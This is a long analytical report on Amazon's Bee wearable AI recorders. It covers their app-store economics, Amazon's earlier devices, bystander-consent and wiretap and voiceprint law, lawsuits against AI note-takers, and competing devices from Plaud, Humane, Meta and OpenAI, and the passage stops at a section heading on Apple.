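They also handle the payments. Bee tells customers in its subscription FAQ to buy Bee Pro through Apple's App Store or Google Play. Apple's standard commission on a subscription has long been 30% in the customer's first year and 15% after that. Google has charged 15% from the start since 2022. At those rates, two annual payments of $99 divide as follows:

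- Through Apple: $44.55 in commission, leaving Amazon $153.45
- Through Google: $29.70 in commission, leaving Amazon $168.30

Amazon may pay less than the standard 30%, because courts and regulators have pushed both companies to change their fees and large developers can negotiate. Emails that a US congressional committee published in 2020 showed that Apple had agreed to take only 15% of the revenue from subscriptions sold through the Prime Video app. With Korshakov's estimate of 830 hours of speech, a 30% fee would cut Amazon's first-year income from a typical wearer from about 12 cents an hour to 8 cents.

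Apple and Google take no commission on physical goods, so Amazon would owe them nothing if a user bought a $5 bottle of dish soap after seeing it in Bee's app. Amazon therefore has a reason to care about the shop link even if each sale is small, although it offers the link only to people who already pay for Pro.

Amazon could avoid much of the commission by selling Bee Pro on its own website, as Plaud does with its plans. After a US court ordered Apple in April 2025 to let apps send customers elsewhere to pay, Amazon did something similar with books by adding a button to its Kindle app that opens its website. Selling through its shop would also make Bee Pro easier to bundle with a Frontier or Prime.

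Limits on background apps could cause more trouble for users. Phones save power by suspending apps that are not on the screen. An iPhone can wake an app when a Bluetooth device sends data, but the app normally has only about ten seconds to respond each time. If the user swipes the app away, the iPhone may not wake it until the user reopens it. Android lets an app keep running if it shows a permanent notification, but some phone makers' battery savers shut such apps down anyway.

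When the app for a device that listens all day stops running, the record can have gaps unless the device can store the audio until the app runs again. Reviewers could test for such gaps by leaving Bee's app in the background for a day while using other apps, then checking which conversations are missing.

Apple also does not let other companies' apps read the messages on an iPhone. If Tom texts Maya that he has already called Priya, Bee may keep reminding Maya to call her. Apple can give its own software access that it denies to Bee, which matters more now that Apple's watches also have listening features.

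### The Fire Phone, Echo Frames and Halo

Amazon once tried to avoid this dependence by making its own phone. The Fire Phone went on sale in July 2014 for $199 with a two-year contract. Its Firefly feature could recognise a product through the camera, or a song through the microphone, and take the user to Amazon's shop to buy it. Firefly was an early version of the idea behind Bee's shop link, except that the user had to press a button.

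Amazon's Fire Phone ran the company's own version of Android, without Google's apps. Within two months of its release, Amazon cut the price to 99 cents with a contract, and in autumn 2014 it took a $170 million charge, largely for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers. It stopped selling the phone in 2015. Easier shopping was not enough to make people give up the apps they already used. Bee's customers have less to give up because they can keep their phones.

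Amazon then put Alexa into accessories for other companies' phones. In 2019, it introduced Echo Frames, glasses with microphones and small speakers, and Echo Loop, a ring with a button for talking to Alexa. Both needed a phone to connect to the internet. Amazon dropped the ring the next year but released newer versions of the glasses. It has not published sales figures for either, so outsiders cannot tell how much Alexa helped sales. Amazon still had not solved the broader problem of extending Alexa beyond the home by January 2026, when Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, told GeekWire that taking Alexa+ further outside the home would be a big push that year.

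Halo, the health-tracking wristband, was the most similar to Bee. It launched in 2020 at $99.99, with a subscription of $3.99 a month after the first six months. It had microphones, and an optional feature called Tone analysed how positive and energetic its wearer's voice sounded during the day. Amazon said it deleted the speech samples after processing them. It later let owners link Halo to Alexa and ask how they had slept.

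Amazon still announced in April 2023 that it would close the Halo line, and the devices and their app stopped working that August. It refunded only purchases from the previous 12 months. Halo faced strong competition from Fitbit and Apple, so its failure does not prove that customers disliked the link to Alexa. But the closure shows that Amazon is willing to shut down a wearable less than three years after launch, which is a serious risk for someone who plans to store years of memories in Bee.

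The Kindle, which has lasted since 2007, is the main exception among Amazon's portable devices. Its connection to the shop is central to its appeal because people buy a Kindle to read books, which Amazon sells. People buy a Bee to remember conversations, which it can do without Alexa or the shop, so the links are more likely to help Amazon keep customers who already like Bee than to persuade new ones to wear it.

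## The people who are recorded without wearing the device

Maya decides when to switch her Frontier on, whether to link it to Alexa and when to delete a conversation, while Tom, across the café table, makes none of these decisions. He has no Bee account, so he cannot open the app to see or correct what the software wrote about him.

Jeff Williams, a former AWS security engineer who is now chief information security officer at Sigma360, objected that the new devices' consent prompt and indicator light reach the wearer, not the people around them (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*). Amazon responded by pointing to safeguards that include automatic shutoff and reminders to ask for permission.

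Amazon's reminders appear when a recording starts. This suits Eclipse, because a call usually has one start and a fixed group of people, but someone who starts Frontier at breakfast and wears it until evening might talk to a dozen people after a single reminder. Automatic shutoff helps even less, because it only limits how long a forgotten device keeps running. It does not tell anyone that the device is on, and it will not end the recording while people are still talking.

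Tom therefore depends on Maya asking him, or on noticing the light and knowing what it means. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* says the green light on the earlier Bee is hard for others to see, especially on the wrist. People often miss lights even in plain view. In a 2015 experiment on laptop webcams, Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues found that 45% of participants noticed the indicator light while working on the computer, and only 5% while doing a task on paper in front of it.

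TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that Bee intended to record only people who had given verbal consent. It is unclear whether Bee ever built this feature. Siegler mentions no such check in his account of his conversation with a bartender.

### One-party and all-party consent

US federal law lets someone record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. The main exception is that one participant's consent is not enough if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong), such as blackmail (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*).

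The rule protects Maya only in conversations she is part of. If she left her Frontier on a meeting table and went out for coffee, it could record her colleagues without the consent of anyone in the room. Something similar has happened with meeting software. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes the case of Lindsay Waninger, a scientist whose employer dismissed her in a remote meeting. Fireflies.ai, an AI meeting assistant, later gave her a transcript that included what her colleagues said after she had left. One of them hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man", and she sued for sex discrimination.

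States can set stricter rules. California, where Bee began, and Washington State, where Amazon has its headquarters, require everyone in a conversation to consent to being recorded. Texas and New York require only one participant's consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*.

California's main rule, section 632 of its penal code, forbids using a device to "eavesdrop upon or record" a "confidential" communication, including one in person, without the consent of all parties (Justia, *CA Penal Code § 632*, 2024). The fine is up to $2,500, and a victim can sue the user for $5,000 per violation. The state's supreme court held in 2002 that a conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, even if the subject is not secret.

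Mobile calls get more protection. Section 632.7 requires everyone on the call to consent to being recorded, even if the call is not confidential, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*. This is especially relevant to owners who use the Eclipse for calls.

Washington State law requires consent to record "private" conversations. To decide whether a conversation is private, courts consider what the participants intended, whether their expectation of privacy was reasonable, where they were and whether anyone else was present, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Washington Recording Law*. A user can obtain consent by announcing the recording to everyone, but the announcement must also be recorded. Bee deletes the audio, so the user could at best show a transcript of the announcement.

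Which consent rule applies depends on where the people in the conversation are, not where Amazon is based. A Frontier owner in Texas can generally rely on the one-party rule when talking to a friend at home. A call to Los Angeles is riskier because in 2006 California's supreme court applied the state's all-party rule to calls between Californian clients and a brokerage office in Georgia, a one-party state.

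### Whether a transcript counts as a recording

Amazon's promise never to store audio might take Bee outside these laws if "record" meant only keeping the sound, because a device that kept only text would then not be recording.

However, the laws also cover other acts. California's includes eavesdropping with a device. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 9.73.030 Intercepting, recording, or divulging private communication* applies to anyone who would "intercept, or record" a private conversation, and it covers telephone calls captured with devices designed to "record and/or transmit" them. Bee transmits speech to a server. Federal law defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and "contents" includes the communication's meaning, so making a transcript probably qualifies. Maya's consent would still make the interception lawful under the federal rule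 if she took part in the conversation.

Maya does not need Tom's permission to write down what he says or repeat it to someone else. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), California's supreme court considered a lawyer who had listened on an extension while a client talked to her husband. The court reasoned that people accept the risk that a listener will repeat what they say, but that a hidden second listener is different, even if that listener is a machine. Amazon could argue that Bee resembles a person taking very fast notes, but a server that transcribes Tom as he speaks looks more like the second listener.

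A pending case against Granola, a note-taking app, may provide a clearer answer. The app transcribes online meetings directly from the user's computer, and the company says it does not save audio. In July 2026, plaintiffs sued the company, partly under California's ban on recording confidential communications. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) says the complaint quotes Granola's marketing: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." If the court decides that Granola's transcripts count as recordings, Amazon will find it hard to argue that Bee's do not.

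Until then, a cautious Bee owner should follow the same rules as someone with a tape recorder.

### What the lawsuits mean for Amazon

Section 632 applies to the person who uses the device, so Maya could be liable for recording Tom without his permission. Plaintiffs have more reason to sue the company behind the software, which has more money and many users. Their chances of winning often depend on whether a court sees the company as the user's tool or as a separate listener.

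Some courts treat the software as an extension of its user, like a tape recorder, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Bloomberg Government reports that others treat a company as an eavesdropper if it can use the conversations for itself, even if it never does. In August 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss claims in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* against a company whose AI assistant answers restaurants' phones. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that both sides had won early rulings and that courts had not drawn a clear line.

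The leading case about note-taking is against Otter, the transcription service. It began with *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), a complaint by a man who was not an Otter customer but had been in a meeting that Otter transcribed. Three more suits followed, and the court combined them. The plaintiffs say that Otter recorded them without consent and used their conversations to train its AI models. Otter replied that it only provides a service to the person who turns it on.

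Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai continue in August 2026, including those under federal and Californian wiretap law, but dismissed the computer-hacking claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge decided only that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter was an eavesdropper, because they said it used the conversations for its own business. Clifford Chance overstates the ruling when it says the court found that Otter was an eavesdropper.

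Several of the plaintiffs failed to show that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). They had to give details of a conversation's substance, not just call it "private" or "sensitive." People who sue over a confidential conversation may therefore have to reveal some of it in a public complaint.

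Amazon has a better defence than Otter, because Bee has promised not to train AI models on users' data. If Bee's encryption works as Korshakov says, Amazon can also argue that it cannot use the conversations, which should help even in a court that considers what a company *could* do with them. To make this argument, Amazon might have to reveal more about the system in court than it has told the public.

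The links to Alexa+ and Amazon's shop weaken that defence. If Tom recommends a book to Maya, who has connected Bee to Amazon.com, his recommendation may help Amazon sell it to her. Maya agreed to this when she turned on the link, but Tom did not. Following the reasoning in the Otter case, he could argue that Amazon was using his words for its own commercial purposes.

A vague request for permission to record may not be enough. In a case against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant, the customer heard that the call "will be recorded". According to Bleicher and Landis, she argues that this did not tell her another company would receive her words and use them to improve its AI. If the court agrees, Maya might need to say more than "Do you mind if I record this?" She would do better to tell Tom that her wristband sends their conversation to Amazon, which turns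 it into text.

Bystanders also have fewer options than users, because they cannot turn off a Bee that someone else is wearing. Being able to turn a feature off mattered in July 2026, when a judge dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet, partly because the plaintiffs could turn the features off themselves and so had no standing to ask for an injunction.

### Recognising a voice

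Permission to record someone does not necessarily include permission to analyse their voice. Siegler's Bee identified family members who had never registered their voices.

Bee could have identified the speakers in two ways. It might have picked up their names from conversation, which would not require analyzing their voices, or it might have stored a numerical description of each voice and matched it with later speech. The second is plausible because, as BGR notes, Bee's earlier privacy notice listed voice patterns among the data it could collect. A reviewer could test this by having a relative speak on another day, without anyone using names, and checking whether Bee still identified them.

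Whether a device creates voiceprints, or measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker, matters most in Illinois, where the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers them. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, before a company collects a voiceprint, it must give written notice, get a written release and publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and how it destroys them. Saying "Sure, go ahead" could be enough consent under California's recording law but not under BIPA.

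Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, the law has counted repeated scans of the same person as a single violation. If Bee unlawfully made voiceprints of 40 people around one wearer in Chicago, the total would be:

- Negligent: 40 × $1,000 = $40,000
- Intentional or reckless: 40 × $5,000 = $200,000

Either amount is far more than Amazon could earn from that wearer's subscription.

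Siegler's relatives never registered their voices, but that might not help Amazon. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois woman sued over recordings from Facebook and Messenger. Meta argued that it had never used them to identify her and that she had never gone through an enrolment process. Judge Susan Illston ruled that neither argument was enough to end the case, writing that the law "applies if it could" identify her. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that whether the recordings could identify her was still in dispute.

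Amazon may have another defence. In 2022, an Illinois appeals court ruled for Apple in a case about fingerprints and face scans because customers controlled the data, which stayed on their own devices. Amazon could argue that Bee's customers also control any voice data because they hold the key. But the comparison is imperfect because Bee's data are on Amazon's servers, which hold working copies of that key.

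Otter and Fireflies already face legal claims over voiceprints. A company that wanted to avoid such claims could label everyone except the device's owner "Speaker 2" or "Speaker 3" and reset the labels for each conversation. If Bee did this, its to-do lists would be less useful, because the software would more often fail to identify who had promised what.

### Siegler and the bartender

Siegler used Bee's summary of a conversation with a bartender to check a disputed hotel charge. He does not mention asking the bartender's permission to record. Whether he needed it depends on which state the hotel was in, which he does not say.

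In New York or Texas, Siegler's own consent would have been enough, because he was part of the conversation and checking a bill is neither a crime nor a tort.

In California, the bartender would have to show that the conversation was confidential. The state's eavesdropping law excludes conversations in public places, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, so an order spoken across a busy bar is probably not protected. A quiet conversation at closing time, when the bartender had reason to think nobody else could hear, would be less clear.

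The result would probably be the same in Washington, because the state's supreme court has held that conversations in public or in front of a third party are generally not private, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's guide to the state. But a bartender who lowered their voice to talk about a sick relative might have a stronger claim than one who took a drink order.

Suppose Siegler had then called the hotel on his mobile phone to complain, with an Eclipse running. That call could have been riskier than the conversation at the bar:

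| Law | At a busy bar | Later call on a mobile phone |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law, New York and Texas | Siegler's consent is enough | Siegler's consent is enough |
| California | Probably needs no consent from the bartender | Needs everyone's consent |
| Washington | Probably needs no consent from the bartender | Needs everyone's consent if the call is private |

The table treats Bee's transcription as recording or interception, which courts have yet to settle.

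Siegler doubted that a court would accept the summary. The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 9.73 RCW Privacy, Violating Right of* has a section on whether courts may admit intercepted communications as evidence. Even a lawful summary would be weak evidence, because a language model wrote it and nobody could compare it with the audio. A hotel manager can accept it more easily than a judge can, which is convenient for the guest but less fair to the bartender, who might be blamed because of a summary they had never seen.

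### How other products tell people

Apple's call recorder gives the clearest warning among the products Bee competes with. It plays an announcement to everyone on the call before it starts recording, so the other person can object or hang up. Frontier has no speaker, so it could not play an announcement itself, but the owner's phone could.

Otter's meeting bot is visible to anyone who looks at the list of participants. Granola has no bot. It can notify participants with a chat message and a video watermark, but Barnes & Thornburg note that both are off by default. Granola tells customers that they are responsible for working out what notice or consent they need. Bee provides reminders but also leaves it to the user to ask for permission.

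A Plaud Note Pro in the middle of a meeting table is easier to notice than a wristband, and its small screen shows whether it is recording. Pebble's Index 01 ring largely avoids recording other people because it is meant only for its owner's dictated notes.

Limitless proposed the most protective system. When it announced its pendant in 2024, it described a "consent mode" that would have left out anyone with an unfamiliar voice until that person agreed aloud. But the software would have had to analyse a stranger's voice to know that it was new, which might itself require written permission in Illinois.

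### Bans and public reactions

Research on how bystanders feel about wearables began before devices like Bee existed. In a 2014 study, Tamara Denning, Zakariya Dehlawi and Tadayoshi Kohno interviewed 31 people in cafés who had been near someone wearing a mock-up of augmented-reality glasses. Most were indifferent or negative. Their answers depended on many factors, including what they were doing at the time, and they were interested in being asked for permission first. The study was small and concerned cameras, which may bother people more than microphones do, although a microphone also picks up people behind the wearer, where a camera isn't pointing.

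Siegler, who likes his Frontier, expects it to disturb many people. He can imagine every large technology company copying it, but also "an immediate backlash" that gets it banned everywhere.

Corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers from meetings before they start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites The New York Times. A wristband is harder to remove than a visible bot. Clifford Chance warns employers about staff who bring their own covert recorders, including clips and devices shaped like credit cards, which are the shapes Frontier and Eclipse come in.

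School rules may restrict Bee without mentioning it. Since September 2025, New York State's public schools have had to keep students off smartphones and other internet-enabled devices throughout the school day. Frontier connects through a phone, so unless it could store hours of audio, it would be of little use to a student whose phone was in a locker.

Bars and restaurants can set their own rules. The 5 Point Café in Seattle banned Google Glass in 2013, before the camera glasses were widely available. The owner could enforce that ban by looking at customers' faces, but staff would find it much harder to tell a Frontier from a fitness band.

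Friend has provoked the most visible hostility of any listening wearable. In autumn 2025, its founder, Avi Schiffmann, spent more than $1 million on advertising in the New York subway, and people covered many of the posters with graffiti. Some of it attacked surveillance, but much of it objected to the idea of replacing human friends with AI, which Bee does not claim to do. Wired's reviewers reported that the pendant made people around them uneasy, which is closer to the problem Bee faces. Frontier may cause less trouble at first because it looks ordinary. If more people learn what it does, its wearers can expect to be asked whether they are recording, as Friend's wearers are.

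## Sales, closures and buyouts among independent makers

People have bought AI recorders despite bystanders' unease. Plaud, the best-known independent maker, reported more than three million users by the end of September 2026. Startups that sold pins, pendants and pocket assistants found far fewer customers, and some have closed or sold themselves to larger companies. Amazon's Eclipse is closer to Plaud's product, while its other device, Frontier, is closer to those startups' products.

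### Plaud's three million users

Plaud launched its first recorder in 2023 with a Kickstarter campaign that raised $1.1 million from about 7,000 backers, according to Asplund's Sacra analysis, *$250M/year Granola for plumbers*. One founder had been a venture capital investor and another owned an electronics factory in Shenzhen. Sacra puts the company's outside funding at only about $5 million, so sales must have paid for most of its growth.

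In June 2026, Plaud announced that it served more than two million professionals in over 170 countries. It also projected $500 million in sales for the year, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026). Four months later, Plaud told reporters in Tokyo that it had passed three million users by 30 September. The second million took about nine months and the third about five (CoRRiENTE, *AI音声デバイス「Plaud」世界累計ユーザー数が300万人を突破*, 2026).

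All of these numbers come from Plaud. The user counts are cumulative, so they include people who have stopped using their recorder. 钛媒体's *Plaud软件年化收入破1亿美元，硬件明星开始软件叙事* gives two million as the number of devices shipped. If that is correct, someone who bought two recorders may be counted as two users.

The growth figures allow a rough check of the $500 million projection. Suppose each new user buys one device at list price, and Plaud keeps adding users at its latest pace until December:

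- New users in 2026: 440,000 (January to April) + 1,000,000 (May to September) + 600,000 (October to December) = 2.04 million
- Device sales at $159 to $189 each: $324 million to $386 million
- Subscriptions at the yearly rate Plaud announced in June: $100 million
- Total: $424 million to $486 million

Discounts and retailers' margins would lower the total, while Christmas sales, second devices and new subscriptions would raise it. The projection looks optimistic but plausible.

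### Who buys a Plaud

Forbes describes Plaud's customers as doctors, lawyers and business people. Asplund adds plumbers and travelling salespeople, who also do much of their talking away from a computer. Siddiqui says the United States, Japan and Europe account for nearly 80% of Plaud's business.

In Japan, more than 1,000 shops stock Plaud's recorders, and Plaud says over 16,000 companies and other organisations use them. Some of these organisations started using them after an employee bought one privately and colleagues noticed it at work.

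A professional can easily justify the price. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour recovers the cost of a $189 recorder by saving about 38 minutes. Someone who wants help remembering to buy dish soap or meet a friend for coffee would find it harder to put a value on that help, and cannot charge the device to an employer.

Plaud's sales are good evidence that people want to record particular conversations, but much weaker evidence that they want to leave a microphone on all day. Plaud's customers mostly choose which conversations to record. Even with the new Plaud One earbuds, the user has to start each recording by hand, according to TechRadar's *The point isn't that it never misunderstands*. Siddiqui nonetheless credits Plaud with proving that there is money in "ambient voice capture".

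### Hardware and subscriptions

Asplund estimates that Plaud's annualized revenue was about $250 million in September 2025, split roughly equally between hardware and subscriptions. The total may not be independent of the company's own forecast. Plaud's co-founder and chief executive, Nathan Xu, told Forbes that month that he expected $250 million in revenue for 2025, according to KrASIA's *Will Plaud's million-selling AI notetakers click at home in China?*

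The equal split is doubtful. It would put subscriptions at about $125 million a year in September 2025, but nine months later Plaud announced that it had reached $100 million, which 钛媒体 says covers subscriptions alone. Either Plaud waited a long time to announce the milestone or Asplund overestimated the subscription share. If Plaud reaches $500 million in sales this year and subscriptions stay near $100 million, they will make up only about a fifth of sales.

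Subscriptions' share of the profit is probably larger. Asplund puts the gross margin on the hardware at about 25%, which leaves about $47 from a $189 Note Pro before advertising and other overheads. A Pro subscriber pays $99.99 a year, and Asplund says the margin on subscriptions is higher.

The $100 million also gives a rough idea of how many customers pay. There would be about one million if all were on the annual Pro plan at the US price, or about 417,000 if all were on the Unlimited plan at $239.99. That is between 21% and 50% of the two million users Plaud had at the time, which is high for a product with a usable free plan. It would presumably be a good result for Amazon if a similar share of Frontier owners kept Bee Pro after the free month.

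Plaud needs the subscriptions because its hardware is easy to copy. According to 钛媒体, competitors can produce a similar-looking recorder within months at half or a third of the price. In China, the DingTalk A1, which uses AI models from the technology group Alibaba, had the highest retail sales of any voice recorder in the first quarter of 2026. Outside China, Pocket's revenue was running at $27 million a year five months after its launch, by Asplund's estimate.

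Sacra sees Bee as a further threat because a $49.99 wristband sold by Amazon could lower what people expect to pay. But cheap copies could undercut Amazon's hardware too.

### Humane, Rabbit and Friend

Humane had far more money than Plaud but sold far less. Two former Apple employees founded the company, which raised $230 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its investors once valued it at $850 million, according to Gizmodo's *Humane Bricks Its AI Pin as It Gets Acquired by HP*. Its AI Pin went on sale in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month, and Humane hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year.

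By August, Humane had sold about 10,000 AI Pins, and customers had returned about 3,000 of them, according to Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell*. About 1,000 other people cancelled their orders after the first reviews. Silicon Republic's *The Humane AI Pin is facing a wave of product returns* gives total sales of just over $9 million and reports that returns outnumbered purchases between May and August. Both articles rely on internal documents that The Verge obtained. Humane said the financial data contained inaccuracies but did not identify any.

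In October 2024, Humane cut the price of its AI Pin to $499 for a version without the original accessories, according to Fortune's *The downfall of AI startup Humane* (2025). Four months later it closed the business. HP took on the software, the intellectual property and most of the staff, but not the pin, according to Nolan's *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* (2025).

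The pins lost their connection to Humane's servers on 28 February 2025, ten days after the announcement, and the company planned to erase any customer data left on the servers. It offered refunds only to people still within their 90-day return period, so someone who bought a pin at the reduced price in October was probably ineligible.

A lower price could not fix the problems Nolan cites from the reviewer Marques Brownlee. Brownlee found the pin slow and unreliable, with terrible battery life, and said it did nothing better than a smartphone.

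The Rabbit r1 is a better test of price, because it cost $199 and needed no subscription. It was a small handheld with a screen and a camera, and Rabbit promised that it would operate apps for its owner. The company sold about 100,000, ten times as many as Humane, but Fast Company reported in September 2024 that about 5,000 people were using one each day. If that was right, people were willing to try the r1 at a low price, but most did not keep using it. Siegler writes that it "gave good demo, but little else". The same could happen to a $74.99 wristband, and sales figures alone would not show it.

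Friend sold even fewer devices. Its founder, Avi Schiffmann, said in autumn 2025 that he had sold about 3,000 pendants. At $129 each, they would have brought in less than $400,000, well under half of what he spent on advertising in the New York subway.

Public dislike only partly explains Friend's weak sales. Schiffmann had been taking orders for more than a year before the posters went up, so demand was already weak when people started defacing them. Few people seem to have wanted a pendant for companionship, so Friend's results are a poor guide to demand for note-taking devices.

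### Limitless and its customers

The closest precedent for Bee is Limitless. It began in 2022 as Rewind, a program that recorded what users saw and heard on their computers and made it searchable. Rewind raised $33 million, according to Asplund's *Why Meta bought Limitless*. In April 2024 the company changed its name and announced a $99 pendant that would do the same for in-person conversations, although its marketing focused on meetings.

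In *Limitless*, Sacra estimates that Limitless earned $1.3 million from pendants in 2024, equivalent to about 13,000 pendants at full price. That is more devices than Humane sold, but Limitless still earned more from its older computer program, which brought in $2.1 million a year.

Meta bought Limitless on 5 December 2025. The startup's chief executive, Dan Siroker, said his team would help Meta build "incredible AI-enabled wearables", according to Engadget's *Meta's latest acquisition suggests hardware plans beyond glasses and headsets*. Limitless stopped selling its pendant. It promised existing owners another year of support and moved them to its Unlimited plan for free, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Acquires AI-Wearables Start-Up Limitless as it Doubles Down on 'Personal Superintelligence'*. Customers in the European Union, Britain and several other countries lost the service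 within weeks.

The promised year ended in early December 2026. Limitless treated its American customers better than Humane had treated its own, but anyone who bought the pendant to build a lifelong memory got two years at most. A company they had not chosen also came to own the service that held their conversations. People who bought a Pioneer from the startup Bee went through the same change of ownership, although Amazon kept their devices working.

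### Whether an all-day listener can survive alone

The figures below come from different dates and mix sales with users, so they show only the rough scale of each business.

| Product | Main use | Price | Reported or estimated scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaud recorders | Sessions | $159 to $189 | More than 3 million users |
| Rabbit r1 | General assistant | $199 | About 100,000 sold |
| Limitless pendant | Meetings and all-day listening | $99 | About 13,000 sold in 2024 |
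| Humane AI Pin | General assistant | $699 | About 10,000 sold, 3,000 returned |
| Friend | Company | $129 | About 3,000 sold |
| Bee Pioneer | All-day listening | $49.99 | Thousands of daily users |

Bee and Limitless sold themselves within five months of each other. Independent makers of AI pendants have become rarer, but Friend has released a new pendant and Meta has announced one of its own. Asplund's conclusion from the second sale, that the market had "collapsed", therefore looks too strong a year later. Asplund also expected glasses and earbuds to take over the pendants' functions.

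A small business that sells all-day listening devices is harder to run than one that sells recorders. Plaud charges heavy users of its recorders more, so its income rises with the amount of speech it processes. A company that wants its customers to record everything cannot easily charge them by the minute. The risk of closure also matters more to those customers because they are building up an archive, while Plaud's customers usually no longer need a meeting recording after a month.

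Neither Amazon nor Meta disclosed the price of its acquisition, so outsiders cannot tell whether the founders were rescuing a failing business or accepting a good offer for a promising one. Both buyers took on the staff, at a time when large technology companies were competing for people with experience of AI hardware. Omi, which makes an open-source pendant, has so far stayed independent.

### Bee's sales and the size of the market

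It is unclear how many people have bought a Frontier since October 2026. Siegler, who bought one, thinks Amazon is playing the device down because it fears a backlash. If he is right, early sales may reflect Amazon's caution more than demand.

Outsiders can look for clues about sales on Amazon's product pages, which show how many customers have left a rating and often a rounded number of purchases in the past month. Neither figure would show how many buyers still wear the device, and the r1's problem was that too few buyers kept using it.

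The market for recorders is easier to estimate. By Asplund's figures, Plaud and Pocket together had annualized revenue of about $277 million around the start of 2026. The whole market was larger, because that figure leaves out the Chinese brands and smaller Western ones. If Plaud meets its projection, its sales alone will take the market past $500 million in 2026. CoRRiENTE reports that the research firm Euromonitor ranked Plaud first worldwide by number of AI note-taking devices sold in 2025. Independent all-day listeners have been a tiny business by comparison. Limitless and Friend earned less than $2 million from their pendants in the sales described above.

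A Frontier buyer who pays for a year of Bee Pro spends $173.99. Amazon would need about 155,000 such customers to match Pocket's $27 million, and about 2.9 million to match the $500 million that Plaud expects. Bee reported "thousands" of users as a startup. If it still had only 5,000 and each spent $173.99, they would bring in about $870,000.

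## Competing devices from Meta, OpenAI and Apple

Amazon is far larger than Plaud or the pendant startups, but it also has competitors closer to its size. Meta has launched a pocket assistant that takes meeting notes, OpenAI is reportedly building a speaker with a camera, and Apple is testing all-day listening on its newest watches. Only Apple's feature does nearly the same job as Frontier.

### Meta's Muse Charm and smart glasses

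In September 2026, Meta showed the Muse Charm, a small device that Kashif's *Meta Muse Charm* (2026) calls a "keychain gadget". On 1 December, Meta's product page still only offered to notify interested customers, but Sunil reported the launch the next day. According to Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026), the device costs $299 and has a 2-inch touchscreen, two cameras, a fingerprint sensor and a 5G connection, so it works without a phone. The price includes 12 months of mobile service, after which owners will presumably have to pay for it.

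The owner presses a button and speaks to Muse, Meta's AI agent. Muse can answer questions, take notes in a meeting, or work on a longer task in the background, such as watching for a cheaper flight. It also offers help without being asked. In Meta's examples, it suggests an indoor activity because rain is coming and reminds the owner to leave for a birthday party. This resembles Amazon's idea of ambient AI, but Muse could offer both kinds of help using a weather forecast and a calendar, without hearing a conversation.

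Meta advertises the Charm for recording sessions rather than listening all day, and promises up to 24 hours of battery life. The Charm therefore resembles Humane's AI Pin more than it resembles Frontier. The Charm and the Pin both have a camera, a mobile connection and a general assistant, though Meta charges less than half of the Pin's original $699 price. If the Charm fails as the Pin did, that too will be weak evidence about Bee's prospects. Meta also bought the pendant maker Limitless in 2025, but it is unclear whether that team worked on the Charm.

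Meta's smart glasses are much better established. Most models have cameras and microphones, and Meta's assistant answers through small speakers near the wearer's ears. When Meta updated the range in September 2025, Ray-Ban Meta glasses started at $379, and a model with a display in one lens cost $799. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes the glasses with Meta, reported selling more than seven million pairs in 2025. That is over twice Plaud's total number of users. But people also buy the glasses to take photos, listen to music and make calls, so sales do not measure how many people want a record of their conversations.

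### OpenAI's speaker

OpenAI has announced that it is developing hardware with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, whose startup it bought in 2025 for about $6.5 billion. Most of what is known about the first product comes from press reports:

- In February 2026, The Information reported that it would be a smart speaker with a camera, due in early 2027. OpenAI was also working on a lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).
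- In July, Bloomberg reported that the speaker would have a battery, no screen, and parts that move on their own (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*). It would answer questions through ChatGPT, control household appliances and learn its owner's habits, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker*.
- In August, reports put the price between $300 and $400 (Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400*). Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* describes a portable device the size of a puck and the shape of a doughnut. It also mentions a legal dispute with Apple.

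A speaker like this would compete with Amazon's Echo more than with Bee. It could pick up a family's holiday planning in the kitchen, but not Maya's conversation with Tom in the café unless she took the speaker with her.

It could still hurt Bee indirectly, because the link to Alexa+ is worth little in a home where everyone asks ChatGPT instead.

### Apple's watches and AirPods

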